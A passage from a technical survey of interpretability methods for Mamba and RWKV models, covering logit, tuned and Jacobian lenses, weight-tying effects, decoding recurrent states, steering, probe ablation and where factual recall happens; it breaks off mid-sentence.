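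The tuned lens's advantage was close to guaranteed, because it becomes the logit lens when $A_\ell$ is the identity and $b_\ell$ is zero, and so should rarely do worse if it is fitted well. The steady fall in perplexity with depth is more informative, because each layer's map is fitted separately and nothing in the fitting forces block 40 to predict better than block 30. This fall suggests that Mamba and RWKV build up their predictions through the layers much as transformers do, at least on average. It doesn't show whether the intermediate readouts reflect steps in the computation, since perplexity measures only how well they predict the next token.

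Under the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV-v4 had similar perplexities in the later layers, but Mamba's was much higher in the early ones, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to its embeddings. They also fitted tuned lenses to several sizes of Pythia, RWKV-v4 and Mamba. At every size, Mamba's tuned lens had higher perplexity than the other two models' at the same fraction of depth. They hypothesize that Mamba's embeddings cause this too.

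### Why early Mamba layers repeat the input

Mamba uses weight tying, meaning that the same matrix turns tokens into vectors and scores the output. The RWKV and Pythia models in the test use separate matrices. According to *VISIT* (2023), the logit lens started from the observation that GPT models also decode with their embedding matrix, which suggested that this matrix could decode the intermediate states too.

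At the bottom of the network, though, tied embeddings tend to make the logit lens predict the input token itself. The stream starts as that token's row of $W_U$, and a vector usually has a large inner product with itself. In the invented two-word model, a tied embedding for "Rome" would be (0, 1), and the logit lens would give Rome 80% before any layer had run. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so this confident prediction is usually wrong and raises perplexity sharply.

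Without weight tying, input embeddings are not pulled towards the output space. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input and output vectors in an untied OLMo-1B transformer and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so the two were almost unrelated. In a tied model, the similarity is 1 by definition.

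None of this arithmetic involves an SSM. Belrose and colleagues saw the echo in BLOOM and OPT, which are transformers, while RWKV-v4, which is recurrent but has untied embeddings, lacked Mamba's excess. The early logit-lens failure is therefore almost certainly due to tied embeddings.

The tuned lens is a harder case, because its learned map could in principle replace a token with its likely successors. Yet in Paulo and colleagues' example from Mamba 130m, the early layers of the tuned lens still predict the input tokens. Lopardo and colleagues provide the best evidence that tying can cause trouble here as well. They fitted tuned lenses to pairs of transformers and measured how far the readout at the input layer was from the final output, in bits of KL divergence:

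| Tied model | Bits | Untied model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | about 17 | Pythia-2.8B | about 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 25 | Qwen3-8B | about 12 |

This result is surprising because a tied model starts out in its output coordinates. The researchers attribute it to the output side dominating the shared matrix during training, which leaves the early layers to work with vectors suited to scoring outputs. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo-1B run, about 70% of the gradient signal reaching the matrix came from its use in scoring outputs. When the researchers multiplied the input-side gradients by five, the matrix moved only slightly, though in the predicted directions. Its cosine similarity to an untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369.

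No pair in the table perfectly isolates the effect of tying. The OLMo models come from separate runs on different versions of the training data, and one Qwen model is twice the size of the other. Still, all three pairs differ in the same direction, and by a large margin.

In the GPT-Neo/Pythia and Qwen pairs, the tied and untied curves start to converge around layer 10, out of 32 and 36 layers respectively. If Mamba's tuned lens stays clearly worse well past the first third of the network, tying probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

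To separate the effect of tying from that of the block, one could train the same Mamba twice on the same data, once tied and once untied, and do the same with a transformer of equal size. Paulo and colleagues tested no untied Mamba and no tied RWKV. If untying brought Mamba's early curve down to the untied transformer's, tying would account for the difference. If a gap remained between the two untied models, it would point to the block itself. Models of 130 million parameters would probably be enough, since the original comparison found the gap at every size.

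Another check needs no training. Because the stream is a sum, subtracting the starting vector $h_0$ leaves only what the blocks have added. If the input token then drops out of the readout, the echo came from the embedding and the blocks had not reinforced it. This would show how much of an early readout comes directly from the input embedding, though it would not compare architectures.

### Mamba-2 and newer models

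Wang and Reid tested the lenses on Mamba-2 2.7B with a different kind of score. Instead of next-token prediction, they used the six sets of prompts from the original J-lens study, each with a known intermediate concept. For every concept they took the best rank that a lens gave it at any block, and turned these ranks into a score from 0 to 1. All the lenses in this table decode the residual stream:

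| Prompts | Mamba-2 logit | Mamba-2 tuned | Mamba-2 J-lens | Pythia logit | Pythia tuned | Pythia J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.296 | 0.353 | 0.470 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.583 | 0.674 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
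| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.377 |

The plain logit lens scored higher on Mamba-2 than on Pythia-2.8B for every set. This is a good sign for transfer, but the comparison favours Mamba-2 because its best rank is taken over 63 blocks rather than 31, and unreadable early layers don't lower the score. The models also differ in tokeniser and ability.

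Comparisons within Mamba-2 are safer. There the tuned lens beat the logit lens on three sets and lost on three, so its advantage in perplexity doesn't carry over to finding intermediate concepts. More surprisingly, the J-lens also beat the logit lens on only three of the six sets, though it did so on all six in Pythia. The most likely explanation is that averaging loses more in Mamba-2. Wang and Reid computed exact Jacobians at 200 text positions and compared them in pairs. The average cosine similarity was only 0.033 at the first layer, 0.161 halfway up the network and 0.537 at layer 56. An average over Jacobians that differ this much may describe none of them well. However, Wang and Reid measured only effects within the same position and did not repeat the test on Pythia, so this explanation remains a guess.

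Logit-lens probabilities on Mamba-2 need extra care because one coordinate of its residual stream accounts for about 85% of the squared length across the middle half of the blocks. This coordinate alone makes the final normaliser shrink all the others by a factor of about 2.6, which flattens the differences between words' scores, apart from whatever the large coordinate itself contributes. The largest coordinate in Mamba-1 accounts for only about 20%, so a 30% probability doesn't mean the same thing in both models, and ranks are better to compare.

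In *Density Field State Space Models*, Shinde (2026) applied the logit lens to each layer of a 48-layer Mamba-2 1.3B with tied embeddings. On "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" worsened over layers 0 to 11, improved rapidly from layer 15 to layer 31, and settled between 2 and 5 from layer 35. Layer 1 still decoded to "is", which looks like an echo of the last input token, since many of the prompts end in that word. By layer 3, the lens produced fragments such as "undle", but a simple classifier could still identify the question type from the same layer-3 vectors with 94% accuracy.

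Shinde concludes that the early layers work in an abstract space with no link to the vocabulary, and that this is distinct from representational drift, but the evidence doesn't support that distinction. The classifier shows that the information is present in some set of coordinates, and the failed lens shows that $W_U$ doesn't match them, which is what drift would look like. Fitting a tuned lens would have been a fairer test. The model is also a heavily compressed copy with mostly 1-bit weights and a perplexity of 49.2, against the original's 14.3, so its layer numbers may not hold for ordinary Mamba-2 models.

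There are few published lens results for other recent designs. Wang and Reid fitted J-lenses to Mamba-3 but reported no logit-lens or tuned-lens scores for it. There appear to be no published results with any of these lenses for Falcon-Mamba or RWKV-7, and Paulo and colleagues' lens results for RWKV cover only version 4.

### Tracing a score back to earlier tokens

A lens applied to a block's output shows which words that output promotes. Logit attribution is also used to identify which earlier tokens are responsible. This is fairly direct in attention, because the output is a sum over earlier positions. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) derives a similar decomposition for Mamba.

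The weighted sum for $y_t$ above already separates the tokens, except that each $c_j$ mixes four positions through the convolution and then passes through SiLU. SiLU is not additive, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) + \mathrm{SiLU}(1) \approx 1.46$ but $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \approx 1.76$. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's share separately and accept the error, which was smaller than with the Taylor approximations they tried. They also trained a version of Mamba without this SiLU, which makes the split exact, and report that it performed the tasks equally well.

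If $y_{t\leftarrow j}$ is the part of the SSM output that comes from token $j$, that token's share of the write, and its direct effect on the score of word $w$, are:

$$T_{t,j}=W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{SiLU}(z_t)\odot y_{t\leftarrow j}\big),\qquad \text{effect on } w = u_w\cdot T_{t,j}$$

Here $u_w$ is the word's row of $W_U$. The method then traces position $j$'s vector back through the earlier layers to the original tokens and adds up the effects over all layers. Mamba-2 has an extra normaliser between the gate and $W_{\text{out}}$. It can be handled like the one in OLMo, by fixing its scale once the full output is known.

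This method applies vocabulary projection to pieces of a write, so it assumes that the pieces are meaningful (Assumption 5) and that there is a shared basis (Assumption 2). It also holds the gate fixed, so it assigns no credit to an earlier token that matters only because it opened or closed the gate.

Pitorro and Treviso tested the split on small models trained to copy a string of 50 tokens. In this task, each copied token should depend on a known source token. On Mamba-2, the logit version had an average precision of 0.70 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. Using only the length of $T_{t,j}$, without reference to any word, gave 0.86.

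The logit version did worse on translation. Its word alignments for French and German sentences had error rates of 0.60 to 0.76, and on Mamba-1 an existing method, MambaLRP, beat it in every comparison. The length measure had error rates of 0.35 to 0.52, but those come from its best layer, while the logit version had to combine all layers. One plausible reason for the gap is that a source word can shape a translation through later blocks without directly raising the score of the output word. All of these scores measure agreement with the alignment a person would expect, not whether removing a token's contribution would change the output.

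## The recurrent state outside the residual stream

A lens on the residual stream cannot show information in a Mamba model's recurrent states until a layer reads it out. Suppose a prompt contains Anna's locker code, then three sentences about the weather, then a question about the code. During the weather sentences, the stream may contain nothing about the code, so a lens will not show it even though it is still stored in the recurrent states.

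### The selective update

The previous section wrote the SSM's output as a weighted sum over earlier positions. When generating text, the layer gets the same result without going back to them. It keeps a table $S_t$ with one row per channel and, in Mamba 2.8b, 16 columns. At each token it updates every entry and then reads the table:

$$S_t[i,n]=e^{\Delta_{t,i}A_{i,n}}\,S_{t-1}[i,n]+\Delta_{t,i}\,B_t[n]\,c_{t,i}$$

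$$y_{t,i}=\sum_{n=1}^{16}C_t[n]\,S_t[i,n]+D_i\,c_{t,i}$$

As before, $c_{t,i}$ is the channel's input after the convolution. $A_{i,n}$ is a learned negative number, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the old entry. The second term adds the new input to the columns in proportion to $B_t$. The layer reads the table by summing its columns, weighted by $C_t$.

The update is selective because the layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from each token's input, whereas SSMs before *Mamba* (2023) used the same values at every step. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both how much of the old entry is forgotten and how strongly the new input is written. If $A_{i,n}$ is −1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old entry and scales the new write by 0.1, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and scales it by 2. A small step at a filler word thus leaves the table almost unchanged.

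At each token, the layer mixes the columns of a table of 81,920 numbers, using the 16 numbers in $C_t$ as weights for every channel. This produces only 5,120 numbers. Content that cancels out in the mixture has no effect on the output until a later token mixes the columns differently.

### How much lies outside the stream

The dimensions given earlier match the Hugging Face configuration file for a Mamba of this size. With these dimensions, each layer's state is 32 times as large as the residual stream at one position.

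Attention's KV cache also lies outside the residual stream. Pythia-2.8B adds a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each to its cache for every token in each of its 32 layers. Mamba's 64 states together contain about 5.2 million numbers. Pythia's cache reaches that size after 32 tokens and 64 times that size after 2,048.

The more important difference for a lens is that the cache keeps tokens separate, whereas a recurrent layer carries one matrix whose shape does not depend on text length (*DeltaLog*, 2026). Once two tokens have written to the same entry, only the sum of their writes remains. If the entry is 5, the writes could have been 2 and 3, or 4 and 1.

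### Projecting a state into words

The state has the wrong shape for the unembedding matrix, but the layer's own output path supplies a map. Write $g_t=\text{SiLU}(z_t)$ for the gate and $\sigma_t$ for the number by which the final normaliser divides. Holding $C_t$, $g_t$ and $\sigma_t$ fixed, the state's direct contribution to the score of word $w$ is

$$\text{score}_w(S_t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,u_w^\top\,\Gamma\,W_{\text{out}}\big(g_t\odot S_tC_t\big)$$

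This is linear in $S_t$: doubling the state doubles the score, and if the state is a sum of parts, their scores add up to the total. The update rule provides such parts. What position $j$ wrote, after decaying until $t$, is

$$S_{t\leftarrow j}[i,n]=\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}e^{\Delta_{k,i}A_{i,n}}\Big)\Delta_{j,i}\,B_j[n]\,c_{j,i}$$

Replacing $S_t$ with $S_{t\leftarrow j}$ gives position $j$'s share of the score. This split by position is exact, whereas Pitorro and Treviso's split by token has to approximate SiLU. Both splits count only direct effects and rely on a shared basis (Assumption 2).

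The quantities held fixed belong to the token doing the reading, and they change the answer. Take a state with two channels and two columns, where $W_{\text{out}}$ sends the first channel to the score for Paris and the second to the score for Rome. A sentence about Anna has written 3 to the first channel in column one, and a sentence about Ben has written 2 to the second channel in column two. The same state then gives:

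| $C_t$ | Gate | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 2) | 0.3 | 4 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | −3 | 0 |

A state therefore has no single decoding into vocabulary tokens. Decoding it with the current token's $C_t$ and gate shows what the layer is contributing now, which a lens on the block's output already reveals. Decoding information the layer holds for a later token requires that token's $C_t$ and gate, and by then the state's entries will have decayed by different amounts.

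The same holds for the linear-attention layers in many hybrid models. In the general form that *SinkState* (2026) gives, the layer decays the state, adds the product of a value and a key, and multiplies the state by a query to produce its output. The key and query play the roles of $B_t$ and $C_t$. Some newer layers also erase what the state holds under the current key before writing, so a later token can overwrite an earlier token's contribution.

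### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the same update to find how strongly each earlier position influences each later one. For one channel, the weight from position $j$ to position $t$ is

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\sum_{n}C_t[n]\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}e^{\Delta_kA_n}\Big)\Delta_jB_j[n]$$

These are the weights $M_{t,j}$ of the previous section, written out. $C_t$ acts as a query and $\Delta_jB_j$ as a key. The product in the middle depends on every token between the two positions, and it has no counterpart in ordinary attention. A large step at one of those tokens weakens the link between earlier tokens and later ones.

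Each channel has its own attention matrix, itself a sum of 16 terms. Mamba 2.8b has 5,120 of these matrices per layer, which is too many to inspect, so Ali and colleagues average over channels in one of their methods. Since the weights can be negative, averaging can hide strong links that differ in sign. The weights also leave out the gate and the output projection, so they show how much of a channel's input arrives but not which words the channel promotes. Leaving out the gate and projection seems to matter in practice. On the translation tests from the previous section, Pitorro and Treviso measured alignment error rates of 0.69 to 0.85 for hidden attention, against 0.35 to 0.52 for their length measure, which includes both.

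Hidden attention is more useful as a place to intervene. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen weights to zero, which blocks information from passing directly from one position to another. Cutting the links from a prompt's subject to its last token in only the third of channels whose states decay slowest had much the same effect as cutting them in all channels. Cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. So a projection of the state could reasonably start with the slow channels.

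### Reading with every query at once

If what is read from a state depends on the query, one option is to try every query. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) does this for a simplified Mamba with one layer and no gate, decay, normaliser or residual stream. The task is associative recall, in which the prompt lists pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, and the model must produce 3 when B appears again.

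In their account, the convolution places each token next to the one before it, so when the layer reaches "3" it also has "B". The layer multiplies a compressed code for the value by a compressed code for the key and adds the result to the state. When B appears again, its code becomes $C_t$. Because the codes are nearly orthogonal, querying the state with $C_t$ returns the value stored with B, plus a little noise from every other pair. Koren and colleagues describe the codes as linear hash functions and the state as a hash table.

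In this model the query depends only on the tokens, so it can be computed for every vocabulary entry. Multiplying the state by all these queries on one side and by the output matrices on the other gives a table of word scores for each possible query. The raw state looked random, but the table closely matched the pairs in the prompt.

The noise limits how many pairs a state can hold. For $N_f$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a stream of $D$ numbers and $N$ columns, they predict a success rate for a single query of about

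$$p\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens and 16 columns, the formula gives 61% for a stream of 32 numbers and 97% for 64. Doubling the pairs to 32 brings the second figure down to about 81%. Trained linear models followed the curve closely. A full Mamba layer followed one of the same shape after Koren and colleagues adjusted a constant to fit. They report the best of several training runs, so the results measure what a state can hold, and an average run may do worse.

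The full table is impractical to compute for a real Mamba, because $C_t$ and the gate depend on the whole context and most layers receive inputs that are very different from token embeddings. A practical substitute would be to record $C_t$ and the gate while the model reads a set of real questions, and then project one state with each recorded pair. Some words in the resulting readings would be interference from other stored items, so a word at rank 40 would be weak evidence that the state contains it.

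Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found some evidence of similar storage in a pretrained model. They studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Their results suggest that layer 39 is a bottleneck, that its SSM stores the names linearly and that its convolution shifts them one position forward. The convolution also mattered in the simplified model, where recall failed completely without it. Some state content is therefore likely to appear one token late when it is attributed to positions.

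### A Jacobian lens for the state

The other option is to average over queries. Wang and Reid do this in what appears to be the first published lens on the state of a selective SSM. They treat all the numbers in $S_{\ell,t}$ as one long vector and average the derivative of the final hidden states with respect to it:

$$J^{S}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\sum_{t'\ge t}h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial S_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

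They then apply this matrix to a state as the J-lens applies $J_\ell$ to the stream. The main version includes the state's effects through later states of the same layer. A second version keeps only the path through the current token's output, so it averages directly over the values of $C_t$ in the fitting text. If only an unusual query reads a kind of content, or if different queries read it with opposite signs, most of its effect will be missing from the average.

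On Mamba-2, the state lens scored higher than the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens applied to the residual stream, for all six sets of prompts from the previous section. It scored 0.795 on order of operations, compared with 0.460 for the J-lens, 0.706 compared with 0.303 on typo correction, and 0.557 compared with 0.475 on multi-step questions. Its score on poetry was still low, at 0.101, and about half of that remained after scrambling the state's coordinates.

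Adding the two J-lens readouts, after scaling each to the same length, raised the multi-step score to 0.679. With a scrambled state, the combination scored 0.431, lower than the stream alone, so adding a second readout does not by itself explain the gain. In the other Mamba models, the state lens beat the stream J-lens on four or five of the six sets. That count slightly favors the state lens, because Wang and Reid used whichever version of it did better on each set.

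A state read just after its update includes the current token's write, so a good score could reflect new computation instead of memory. Wang and Reid checked this by reading the state before the update. The overall result held except on typo correction, where the current token writes the correction. They also gave the models lists of 80 words and tried to decode earlier words at later commas. Some words remained readable in the state while their visibility in the stream changed, but other cases didn't fit the simple pattern in which a concept leaves the stream and the state then carries it.

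### How much of the text survives

The state lens detects concepts but can miss exact wording. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tested how well exact wording can be recovered by training a second Mamba to reconstruct a text from the final states of a frozen Mamba. For the 130-million-parameter model, overlap with the original text (ROUGE, out of 100) fell from 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens to 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256.

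Numbers were the worst category. In news text of 256 tokens, the reconstructions omitted 50.8% of them for the smallest model and 22.7% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Part of the gap between numbers and other categories may come from the decoder, which can use learned patterns of English to fill in a missing "the" but not a missing number such as 4312.

Raw storage is probably not the limit, since specifying 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,280 takes about 4,000 bits and this model's states contain roughly 590,000 numbers. But the frozen model learned to predict the next token, which seldom requires the exact text from 200 tokens back. Interference of the kind Koren and colleagues describe may also waste much of the space.

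### Changing the state

Paulo and colleagues used steering to test whether a state's content affects what the model does. They gave Mamba 2.8b and RWKV-v5 7b pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one with an answer that showed a behaviour such as myopia and one with an answer that didn't, and averaged the difference between the resulting states. Adding a multiple of that difference to the state changed how often the model showed the behaviour. In another test, one edit to RWKV-v5's state just before its reply was enough to produce a story about dogs in French, whereas steering through the residual stream normally means adding a vector at every generated token.

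Steering the state and the stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because steering the stream already changes the state. The architecture does work this way, since each layer computes its writes to the state from the stream. But the response can also saturate, so even the effects of two edits to the stream at different layers might not add up. A better test would steer the stream while holding the states at their original values. Experiments that swap whole states between runs of hybrid models, covered in a later section, come closer to this.

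Wang and Reid steered with directions from their state lens. A simple way to replace concept $a$ with concept $b$ is to measure the state along $a$ and move that amount towards $b$:

$$S' = S+(S\cdot a)(b-a)$$

If the state has a negative component along $a$, the original J-lens swap moves the state away from $b$. Using the absolute value $|S\cdot a|$ fixes the sign. In all five models tested with both edits, the corrected one more often put the substitute among the top five outputs when the model had to name an item from a category. Editing only the state also worked.

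Reasoning was harder to redirect. If a question requires identifying Brazil and then naming its language, changing Brazil to Mexico should give Spanish, but the corrected edits often made the model output the substituted concept, in this case Mexico. That suggests the edit made the word more likely to be output without changing the fact later layers used. In Mamba-3, editing the residual stream as well as the state could undo a redirection that had worked through the state alone.

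Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a cruder intervention that gives less information about content. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, they multiplied selected SSM activations by 2 or 5 and reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M they selected 668 of 768 candidates, so the intervention is close to amplifying one layer's SSM as a whole.

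### When deleting a direction has no effect

The opposite test is to delete something and see whether the model fails. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can easily mislead, using Mamba-130M fine-tuned on two tasks that require a running count. The model reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s in Parity, and how many brackets are open in Dyck. All the interventions were on the residual stream, but the problem applies equally to recurrent states.

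Jiang first patched the stream after block 22, at a position in the middle of the sequence, with its value from a run that had a different answer. This recovered 97.5% of the difference in the answer's score on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck, even though every other position still came from the wrong sequence. The count must have reached that position through the recurrent states or the convolutions, but by block 22 the stream contained nearly everything needed for the answer, which is not very surprising with only one block left to run.

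Jiang also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the count from the stream, and deleted the direction it used. At the last block, where the probe was most accurate, the deletion had almost no effect on either task. But a new probe trained after the deletion generally recovered the count about as accurately as before, so the result doesn't show that the model can do without the count. If a vector stores the same number twice, as in $(y, y)$, deleting one coordinate leaves the other intact.

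Jiang then deleted directions one after another, retraining the probe each time. Removing up to 256 of them reduced Mamba's above-chance accuracy on Parity by 89%, whereas removing as many random directions reduced it by 1.3%. The removal was still incomplete, since a new probe scored 63.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

Each layer's state in Mamba 2.8b has 81,920 coordinates that could hold such copies, compared with 768 in Jiang's residual stream. If deleting one lens direction from a state doesn't change the answer, the first check should be whether a newly fitted readout can still decode the concept from that state.

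## How Mamba recalls facts

When Mamba completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", the answer comes from its weights. Transformers seem to look up such facts mainly in their feed-forward networks, which Mamba doesn't have. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) looked for an equivalent in Mamba 2.8b and ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Most of these experiments are causal tests rather than lens readings.

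### An early site and a late site

The researchers began with activation patching on 400 facts from six relations, such as countries and their capitals or companies and their headquarters. For each fact, they patched single vectors from the original run into a run with a different subject, such as "Pelé professionally played", which gives "soccer". If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the effect of a vector is

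$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original probability, and 0 means that it does nothing.

Patching the residual stream had large effects at two sites: the subject's last token ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and the prompt's last token ("played") in the later layers. Patching the prompt's last token had almost no effect up to layer 46 of 64, after which the effect jumped to about 1. Earlier studies of GPT models had found the same two sites. The division between layers was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

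Shinde found a switch at a similar depth in the compressed 48-layer Mamba-2 model, using ten capital cities. Swapping the last token's hidden state between two countries' prompts reversed which capital was more probable. For all 45 pairs, the reversal came between layers 32 and 36, which is 67% to 75% of the way through the network, compared with 72% for layer 46 of 64. The capitals were unlikely answers, though, with probabilities of only 0.001 to 0.01.

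Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that left-to-right training produces the two sites in any architecture, because the model can't recognise the subject until it reaches the subject's end. That is probably not the whole explanation, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in models that fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. This evidence would be weaker if those models were initialised from left-to-right models, as some diffusion models are.

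The late site is unsurprising, because a late state at the final position already contains most of what the model has computed. The early site is harder to interpret, because the vector at "Jordan" carries both the subject's identity and anything the model has retrieved about him, and restoring either could bring back "basketball". A large effect there therefore doesn't show that the model has already retrieved the sport.

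### What happens at the subject token

A second experiment, path blocking, comes closer to showing when the lookup happens. Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject's last token, as before, but then forced a component of the later blocks at that position to keep its values from the Pelé run. This should make little difference if the restored vector already contained everything needed. Before about layer 27 or 28 it made a large difference, so the blocks at the subject token were apparently still adding information that the answer depends on, a process called enrichment. Part of the difference may instead arise because the blocked components also write information about Pelé into the stream.

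In Pythia, enrichment most plausibly happens in the feed-forward networks, because patching their outputs has an effect at the early site and not at the late one. No component of Mamba shows this pattern. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the SSM output, the gate and the block's complete write in windows of ten layers. The SSM output had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention outputs in GPT models. The gate's effect was weak at both sites, though larger at the early one, and the complete write had strong effects at both.

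In path blocking at the subject token, blocking the complete write from the output projection, $W_{\text{out}}$, did the most damage, followed by blocking the gate and then the SSM output. This ranking is limited evidence that $W_{\text{out}}$ is the most important part, because blocking the write also blocks everything that the gate and the SSM output contribute, so it was likely to come first anyway.

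To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the separate effects of the gate and the SSM output from the effect of the write. This left a large remainder at the early site, which they attributed to $W_{\text{out}}$. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add, but the block multiplies the SSM output by the gate. Suppose both are 1 in the Jordan run and 0 in the Pelé run. Restoring either one alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, and restoring both gives 1. The remainder is then 1 even if $W_{\text{out}}$ passes the product on unchanged. $W_{\text{out}}$ is also the same matrix in both runs, so it can't be what differs between them. A safer conclusion is that recall at the subject token depends on the gate and the SSM output jointly, which would also explain why neither has much effect there alone.

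Editing the weights tests the role of $W_{\text{out}}$ more directly. Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats a matrix as a memory and changes it slightly so that the vector for one subject produces a new value, for example making Emmanuel Macron the president of England. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried it on 2,000 facts. It worked in all three of the block's large projection matrices across a range of early and middle layers. $W_{\text{out}}$ gave the best balance between changing the fact, keeping the change when the prompt was rephrased and leaving similar facts alone. In $W_{\text{out}}$ and the gate's matrix, performance dropped after about layer 43, which fits the patching results. However, an edit can succeed somewhere the model doesn't normally store the fact, and earlier work on transformers found that patching results poorly predict the best place to edit.

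### The linear relation test

Sen Sharma and colleagues also asked how complicated the step from subject to answer is. Their test, taken from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), replaces everything the model does after a chosen layer with one matrix and one constant vector.

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token, and let $F_r(h)$ be the final hidden state at the end of a prompt that expresses relation $r$, such as "plays the sport of". Close to an example subject $h_i$, the function is roughly linear:

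$$F_r(h)\approx F_r(h_i)+J_i\,(h-h_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $F_r$ at $h_i$. Averaging over $n$ example subjects, and adding a scale factor $\beta$, gives

$$\hat F_r(h)=\beta\,\bar J_r h+b_r,\qquad \bar J_r=\frac1n\sum_i J_i,\qquad b_r=\frac1n\sum_i\big[F_r(h_i)-J_i h_i\big]$$

The last step projects $\hat F_r(h)$ onto the vocabulary. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the resulting top token matches the model's own answer.

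The scale factor $\beta$ is there because the average Jacobian tends to understate how much the answer changes from one subject to another. Suppose that for the relation "capital of", the constant part favours Paris over Rome by 1 point, and the subject-dependent part favours Rome by 0.6 when the subject is Italy. The test then gives Paris with $\beta=1$ and Rome with $\beta=2$.

With five examples per relation, the approximation was more than 50% faithful for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. A difference of one relation around an arbitrary threshold means little, so the two models look about equally linear by this measure. In both models, the approximation did badly on relations with many possible answers, as Hernandez and colleagues had already found in transformers. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods they tried exceeded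 6% faithfulness on that relation.

This test is a close relative of the J-lens, as Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, point out. Both average Jacobians and then apply the model's own last two steps. The differences are in what they average and what they keep:

| | Linear relation test | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Text used for fitting | A few prompts about one relation | About 1,000 ordinary passages |
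| Derivatives start at | The subject's last token | Every position |
| Derivatives end at | The prompt's last token | The same position and all later ones |
| Constant term | Kept | Dropped |
| Fitted choices | Layer and scale, and in Mamba also the rank of $\bar J_r$ | None for each relation |

Sen Sharma and colleagues in effect applied a lens to facts in Mamba, fitted separately to each relation. Hernandez and colleagues use the same map for visualisation and call it the attribute lens. Sen Sharma and colleagues report no logit lens or tuned lens in their paper or its appendices.

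High faithfulness doesn't necessarily mean the model has a separate linear map for each relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tested each map on the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract coarse properties that recur across relations. Rohweder and colleagues reach a related conclusion with an "entity lens", which averages Jacobians over prompts of the form "France is known for" that don't mention the relation tested later. Across 28 relations in the transformer OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness tended to be higher where this lens ranked the model's answers higher (rank correlation 0.74). How linear a relation looks therefore seems to depend largely on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's hidden state. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on Mamba.

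### Hiding tokens from later positions

The experiments above don't show how information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. In a transformer, researchers can test a route with attention knockout, which sets an attention weight to zero so that information can't pass directly from one token to another in that layer.

Sen Sharma and colleagues could not find a clean equivalent in Mamba. Because of the block's convolution, the input $x_k$ of token $k$ enters the SSM at four positions, through $c_k$, $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$. Removing its effect on a later token's output would require subtracting its share of all four, but SiLU is nonlinear, so that share can't be separated exactly. When they subtracted only the part that arrives through $c_k$, Mamba could often still use information from the token.

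They settled for a blunter test. At the chosen token, they replaced $x_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This hides the token from all later positions in those layers. On 700 facts, the probability of the right answer fell most in these cases:

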